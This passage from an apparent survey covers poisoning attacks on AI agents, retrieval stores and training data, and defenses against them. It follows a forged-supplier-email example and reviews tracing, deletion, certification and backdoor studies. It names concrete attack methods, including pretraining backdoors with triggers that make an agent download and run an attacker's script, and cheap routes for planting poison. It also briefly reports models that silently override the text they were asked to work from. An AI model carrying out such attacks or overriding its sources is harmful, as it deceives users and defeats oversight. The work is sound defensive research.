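*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that separates permission to trust data from approval to perform an action. An employee who approves a payment to Harrow may check the amount and the supplier's name without considering whether account 9934 belongs to Harrow, so approving the payment does not confirm the account.

To confirm it, the firm needs evidence that the attacker doesn't control. An employee could phone Harrow on a number the firm had on file before the letter arrived. This would work even if the attacker had taken over Harrow's mailbox, but not if the attacker had already changed the phone number in the firm's records, so contact details need as much protection as account numbers.

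People who are asked for approval too often start approving requests without reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. The firm could instead require a call only when an account number changes. If it makes 400 payments in a month when six suppliers change banks, it would need six calls instead of 400 approvals. The software should then tie each confirmation to the exact account number, so that approval for one account can't authorize a payment to another. Lin and colleagues describe PerMIT, a memory defense that uses this kind of confirmation and limits each one to one value and one tool.

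### Tracing a wrong answer

If a false claim gets past these controls, the firm has to find where it came from. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a method for doing this in text corpora. It starts when a user reports a question and its wrong answer. RAGForensics retrieves the top-$k$ passages for the question and asks a language model whether each one encourages that answer. It sets aside the passages that do and searches again, until it has found $k$ passages that don't. The operator can then delete the flagged passages.

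In tests with three attacks on three datasets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean ones. When attackers added the correct answer to their passages as a disguise, it missed up to 4.7%. It can't trace attacks meant to produce any wrong answer rather than a particular one.

RAGForensics also relies on honest reports. The method has the model ignore whether the answer is true, so if an attacker reported 2210 as a wrong answer, it would probably flag Harrow's genuine letter. A firm should confirm that an answer is wrong before deleting anything that supports it.

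*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by largely the same team, argues that RAGForensics fails when attackers hide the link between a passage and the answer. Its new method, RAGOrigin, ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and splits it into groups of $k$ passages. It runs the system on each group in turn, and stops once enough groups no longer produce the wrong answer. This narrows the search from millions of passages to a few groups. RAGOrigin then scores each remaining passage on its similarity to the question in the retriever's embeddings, its relevance in meaning, and its influence on the answer. It averages the three scores and clusters the passages by the result to separate the poisoned ones. The researchers report high accuracy against 15 attacks, including three designed to evade the method, but RAGOrigin also assumes that users report errors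 honestly.

TRACE, the detector from Chen and colleagues, doesn't need a report. It measures the influence of each token in a retrieved passage as

$$I(x_i) = \left\|\nabla_{x_i} \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right\|_2$$

where $x_i$ is the token's embedding and $y$ is a stock phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". A high value means that a small change to the token would greatly change how likely the model is to produce the phrase. TRACE looks for influential words that recur across several passages, then repeats the test with those words in place of the stock phrase. On two of the three datasets, it identified the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

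At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics, and it was faster. However, even a less sensitive setting raised false alarms for 13% of clean questions. The rate rose to 39% on 17 questions where at least three honest passages supported the same answer. Three genuine letters that all gave account 2210 could therefore trigger a false alarm. TRACE would probably miss a single forged notice, because even the most sensitive setting requires the same words to recur in three passages. Like RevPRAG, TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations.

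### Removing what came from the poison

These methods find the text that the model read just before it answered. When the purchasing agent gives account 9934 on Thursday, that text may be its own note from Monday. The firm has to follow the note's parents back to the forged email, then look for everything else that came from the email. Deleting the email alone could leave all of the following:

| What remains | How it got there | What the firm must do |
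|---|---|---|
| A memory that Harrow uses account 9934 | The agent saved it after reading the email | Delete it |
| The triple (Harrow Castings, *has account*, account 9934) | GraphRAG extracted it from the email | Delete it unless an independent source supports it |
| A summary of Monday's work | The agent combined the email with genuine messages | Write it again without the email |
| A record of a successful payment to 9934 | The agent acted on its memory | Mark the payment as fraudulent |
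| A procedure for paying Harrow | The agent saved the steps it had used | Rebuild it and restore the telephone check |

Deleting a record may even create another copy of it. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that learn new procedures from old ones. Removing the harmful original procedures recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all the procedures derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

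When a user asks LinEra, Ameur and colleagues' system, to forget a message, it makes every memory derived from that message unreadable without having to find those memories. The system encrypts each memory with a key that it can compute only from the keys of everything the memory was derived from. To forget a message, it permanently loses the ability to compute that message's key, and therefore the keys of all memories derived from it. Copies in backups become unreadable too.

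The researchers tested this with 71 secrets planted in ten long conversations. They assumed the attacker had every file and the system's current keys. After ordinary deletion of the original messages, the attacker could recover 70 of the secrets. Giving each memory an independent key only reduced this to 67, because the derived memories remained readable. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none. The experiment concerned privacy, but it is relevant to poisoning because a summary can copy a false account number as easily as a secret.

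LinEra also erases a lot of harmless information, since it counts everything the model saw as a parent. If a memory has $f$ original messages among its ancestors and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, its chance of surviving is about

$$(1-p)^f$$

When each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 150 has only a 22% chance. In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarized whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The F1 of the system's answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message groups. Writing new memories from the surviving messages restored the quality of the answers but required more calls to the model.

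A firm dealing with a poisoning attack might not want LinEra's permanent erasure, because it would need the forged email as evidence. It could instead use the same record of parents to move the email and its descendants somewhere the agent can't search. If there were a second copy of the email, the firm would have to trace that copy's descendants separately.

Restoring a backup from before Monday is simpler, but it also removes every genuine memory saved since then. Neither method recovers money the agent has already sent to account 9934.

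## How defenses at runtime compare with defenses during training

The defenses so far protect the stores an agent consults. Most of them do little about poisoned data a model has already been trained on, because nobody can delete a document from a model's weights the way a firm can delete a forged email from a store.

### How poison gets into the weights

A developer first pretrains a language model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then uses smaller, selected sets of examples to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In pretraining, software adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model predicts each token from the ones before it as well as possible:

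$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma}\ \sum_t -\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of genuine documents and $\Gamma$ is the set of planted ones. In PoisonedRAG's formula, $\Gamma$ is part of a corpus, and a planted passage has an effect only when a search returns it. In training, every planted document changes the weights slightly, and the change remains after the developer discards the document.

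Most research on training-time poisoning concerns backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the model's input contains a trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

Planting the text can be cheap. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content, so an attacker can buy an expired address and put new content there. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, at about $60.

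### 250 documents

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

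The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents were 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers measured success by the perplexity of the model's output. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already made the text noticeably worse.

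The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers trained a model to switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found the same pattern when fine-tuning agents to make hidden tool calls, although no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

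Producing gibberish is a simple behavior with limited value to an attacker, and Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish attack without any post-training. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

### What survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to trigger a more dangerous behavior, making an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They ran a complete training process, pretraining models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-training the models on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer.

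The most effective poison was a set of ordinary-looking technical documents that described the command as the correct response to the trigger. When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command for 92.7% of prompts. The rate was only 3.2% with imitation conversations that demonstrated the behavior. With the technical documents, it was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters placed in material the agent read.

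These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The risk in a single attempt may be much lower, because a command issued in 8% of attempts would appear at least once in 32 about 93% of the time. But a real agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs the agent to run the script only once.

This attack also needed far more than 250 documents. A poison rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked for 1.4% of prompts, and with 50,000 it worked for 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference is probably noise. Hu and colleagues didn't try so few documents with the file-path trigger, which might have done better.

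Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined how an outsider could get text into the training data through comment sections. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. Software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

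$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Automated commenting software could do this, but Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them, so real spam controls might raise the number.

Their poison favored one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Post-training removed more of this bias from larger models. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept 14%. In Hu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable even after post-training. The type of behavior may explain the difference. Clean examples can correct a general preference, but they rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor.

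### Why the number can matter more than the share

Adding clean data offers little protection against either PoisonedRAG, which needs five poisoned passages per question, or Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which needs 250 poisoned documents. A retriever passes on only the highest-scoring passages, so millions of irrelevant ones don't compete with the poisoned ones. Training uses every document, but clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they probably do little to counteract what the model learns about it. Larger models can also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

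The two numbers aren't directly comparable. PoisonedRAG would need 500 passages to change the answers to 100 unrelated questions. A backdoor planted with 250 documents can affect any input, but only if the input contains the trigger.

The share matters more when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with various shares of poison, $\varepsilon$, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. The results roughly followed

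$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $C$ is a constant and $a$ depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. If $a$ were 2, as their theory predicts for a smooth training objective, halving the share of poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured values of $a$ weren't whole numbers, but more clean data still reduced the damage. An attacker who wants general damage therefore has to keep up with the size of the dataset, and one who plants a backdoor may not.

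### Where the defender has the advantage

The table compares the two kinds of defense.

| | Protecting a store at runtime | Protecting training data |
|---|---|---|
| When the defender can inspect the data | Before indexing and again at each search, but only at the moment of reading for live web pages | At any time before training, but the data may run to hundreds of billions of tokens |
| Whether the defender knows the question | Yes, once a user asks it | No |
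| Cost | Recurs with every question | Mostly falls on each training run, although voting also makes every answer more expensive |
| How quickly an attacker can test and adapt | Often within hours, by asking the system the target question | Usually only after the developer releases the model, unless the attacker trains a stand-in |
| Users one success can reach | People who share the store and ask a related question | Anyone who uses the model, if their input contains the trigger |
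| How the defender finds the source | Checks the passages retrieved for the wrong answer, or traces a memory's parents | Searches the whole dataset without a record of which documents shaped the answer |
| How the defender undoes the damage | Deletes the poison and everything derived from it | Trains further on clean data, which may not work, or retrains the model |

A runtime defender knows the question, so they can concentrate on about ten passages and check each one slowly and carefully. A developer who screens training data doesn't know what the attacker wants, and needs a method that takes little enough compute to run on the whole dataset.

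But the developer can tolerate more false positives, so training filters can use much stricter thresholds. If a filter wrongly discards 1% of a web-scale dataset, the model will probably be about as good, because other documents contain similar information. At runtime, the purchasing agent can't answer the question if a filter wrongly blocks the only letter with Harrow Castings' account number.

Even a strict filter has to miss very little, because an attacker can plant extra documents to make up for those it removes. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset has to plant 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. The added work matters most when planting is already difficult. Given the odds that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, a 90% filter would raise the number of pages an attacker has to target from about 190,000 to 1.9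 million.

Slow feedback also helps the developer, because someone poisoning training data may have to wait months to see whether the attack worked. Kumar and Sahaym's attacker, by contrast, could keep querying a runtime detector until a document got past it. An attacker can still rehearse on a small model, though, and Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded without knowledge of the developer's model or post-training, so keeping those details secret offers limited protection.

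Suppose that screening the training data adds $1 million to the cost of a training run, and checking retrieved passages adds one cent per question. The two cost the same after 100 million questions, and beyond that checking costs more. A popular model answers that many questions quickly, but a manufacturing firm's purchasing agent never will. The firm also can't control how someone else trained its model, so it can usually choose only runtime defenses.

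### Deep Partition Aggregation

Certificates exist for training data too. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training examples among many classifiers that vote, an approach PGNNCert later applied to graphs. A hash function assigns each example to one classifier, so adding or deleting an example changes at most one vote. The number of changes the certificate covers again depends on the winning class's lead in votes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

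The method works best when each classifier can learn from very little data. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 classifiers on about 50 images each. Individually the classifiers were 77% accurate, but their vote was 96% accurate. For at least half of the test images, the vote was correct and would have stayed correct after any 448 changes to the training set. CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, was harder. With 50 classifiers, the vote was 70% accurate, and at least half of the test images could withstand nine changes. With 250 classifiers, accuracy fell to 56% and the number of changes to five, because each classifier had too few photographs to learn from.

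According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also applies to backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool classifiers trained on clean data.

RobustRAG's votes work in a similar way, but its budget covers only the poisoned passages retrieved for one question. An attacker who plants 500 passages, each retrieved for a different question, stays within a budget of one for every question. Deep Partition Aggregation's budget covers changes to the whole training set, because each training example helps train one of the classifiers and could affect its vote on any input. The nine changes on CIFAR-10 are therefore the attacker's total across the training set. Sharding a retrieval corpus would likewise give a budget for the whole corpus.

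Sharding was of little use for facts that only a few documents state, and training has a similar limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an answer right, it can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defense when it uses the most data-efficient learner. In retrieval, one document can be enough to answer a question, so $n$ is 1 and $N$ is the number of documents that state the fact. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger guarantees than Deep Partition Aggregation by using each example in several classifiers.

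Neither version is practical for a large language model. A defense would need at least 500 models to withstand 250 poisoned documents, even if the models always agreed. Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on 260 billion tokens, which would leave 520 million for each of 500 models. At the 20 tokens per parameter they used, each model would have 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion, far too few to run a capable agent.

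### When one attack uses both routes

Hu and colleagues' rare-string trigger combines training-time and runtime poisoning. Planted training documents teach the model to associate the trigger with a command, and a web page that the agent reads later supplies the trigger. The page doesn't need to contain a false claim or an instruction, so a filter for either would miss it. The system could remove unusual characters from everything it retrieves, but that wouldn't work if the trigger were an ordinary file path, which the agent may need for its task.

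Hu and colleagues recommend checking the agent's actions before it carries them out, for example by restricting which commands it can run or requiring a person to approve risky ones. These checks work wherever the command came from. CaMeL protects less completely against a backdoor in its planning model. That model never reads web pages, so a trigger hidden in one can't reach it. But if the user's own request contains the trigger, the model could put the attacker's command into the plan, and only the policy on the tool that the command uses could stop it.

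The same page can also spread a false claim through both training data and retrieval. If enough copies of the claim enter the training data, the model may learn it, and a later search may return one of those copies. A defense such as TrustRAG, which compares retrieved passages with what the model learned in training, would then find no conflict, so the comparison is useful only if the attacker hasn't influenced both.

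### Checking a model against a knowledge graph

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues used a knowledge graph to catch false statements from a poisoned model. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public training dataset, by adding medical misinformation that a language model had written. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where they did the work, poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. TechSpot reports that neither changing the prompt nor further instruction training fixed them.

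The screening software finds medical terms in the model's output and checks the statements about them against relations in a biomedical knowledge graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. It doesn't need access to the model's weights or training data, so a hospital could use it with a commercial model.

The screen depends on the graph being accurate, and attackers can poison medical graphs too. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), built a medical graph from 3.8 million papers and used software to generate fake abstracts that promoted particular drugs. For 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they targeted, one fake abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 candidates for the disease into the top ten.

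Those rankings came from embedding models, which Alber and colleagues' screen doesn't use. But a screen that looks up relations in a graph could fail after a single false relation enters it. Yang and colleagues replaced the drug and disease in real abstracts with an unrelated pair. Each of four extraction methods added the false relation to the graph for at least 30% of the pairs.

Alber and colleagues used a validated graph, which should be harder to poison than one built automatically from new papers. Yang and colleagues found that a graph built from peer-reviewed papers resisted poisoning better than one built from preprints. A hospital could therefore have experts approve new relations before the screen uses them, though the screen might then reject true statements about recent treatments. If the same fake paper entered both the training data and the graph, the model would repeat the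 false claim and the screen would approve it.

### Training a model to doubt what it reads

A developer could also train a model to be more skeptical of retrieved text, as a defense against poison it encounters at runtime. The evidence for this here is indirect.

Many models do seem too willing to answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) gave 39 models the same questions twice, once with a passage that supported an answer and once with one that didn't. Most models tended to invent an answer when the passage was insufficient, but there was a trade-off between answering and abstaining correctly. When the training examples of answering and abstaining came from different sources, models could learn to recognize the source instead of judging whether the passage was sufficient. A model trained on genuine encyclopedia articles and crude forgeries might likewise learn to distrust the forgeries'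 writing style.

Models handle poisoned documents less well than missing information, because a forged passage appears to contain exactly what the user asked for. A model trained to doubt every letter about Harrow's bank account would also doubt the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had this problem in tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues, where it usually rejected a genuine product along with the invented ones.

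*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that safety training can also lead a model to silently override the text it was asked to work from. Leaving out the safety data made the models more faithful to their source text overall but substantially less aligned.

Training a model to doubt the passages it retrieves is less worthwhile when poison is rare. Suppose training reduces the share of false passages a model accepts from 50% to 20%, and the share of true ones from 95% to 90%. If one question in 1,000 retrieves poison, then among 100,000 questions the training prevents 30 false answers and loses 4,995 correct ones, or about 167 for each false answer prevented. This might be acceptable for changes to bank details, where the agent can ask an employee to telephone the supplier, but not for every question about a delivery date.

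A more selective approach would be to train the model to consider each passage's source. Labeling planted passages as less trustworthy roughly halved GRAGPoison's success on one set of questions, even without special training. A model trained on such labels could learn to accept an account number from a confirmed supplier record but treat the same number in an email as doubtful. The surrounding software would still have to label the sources correctly.
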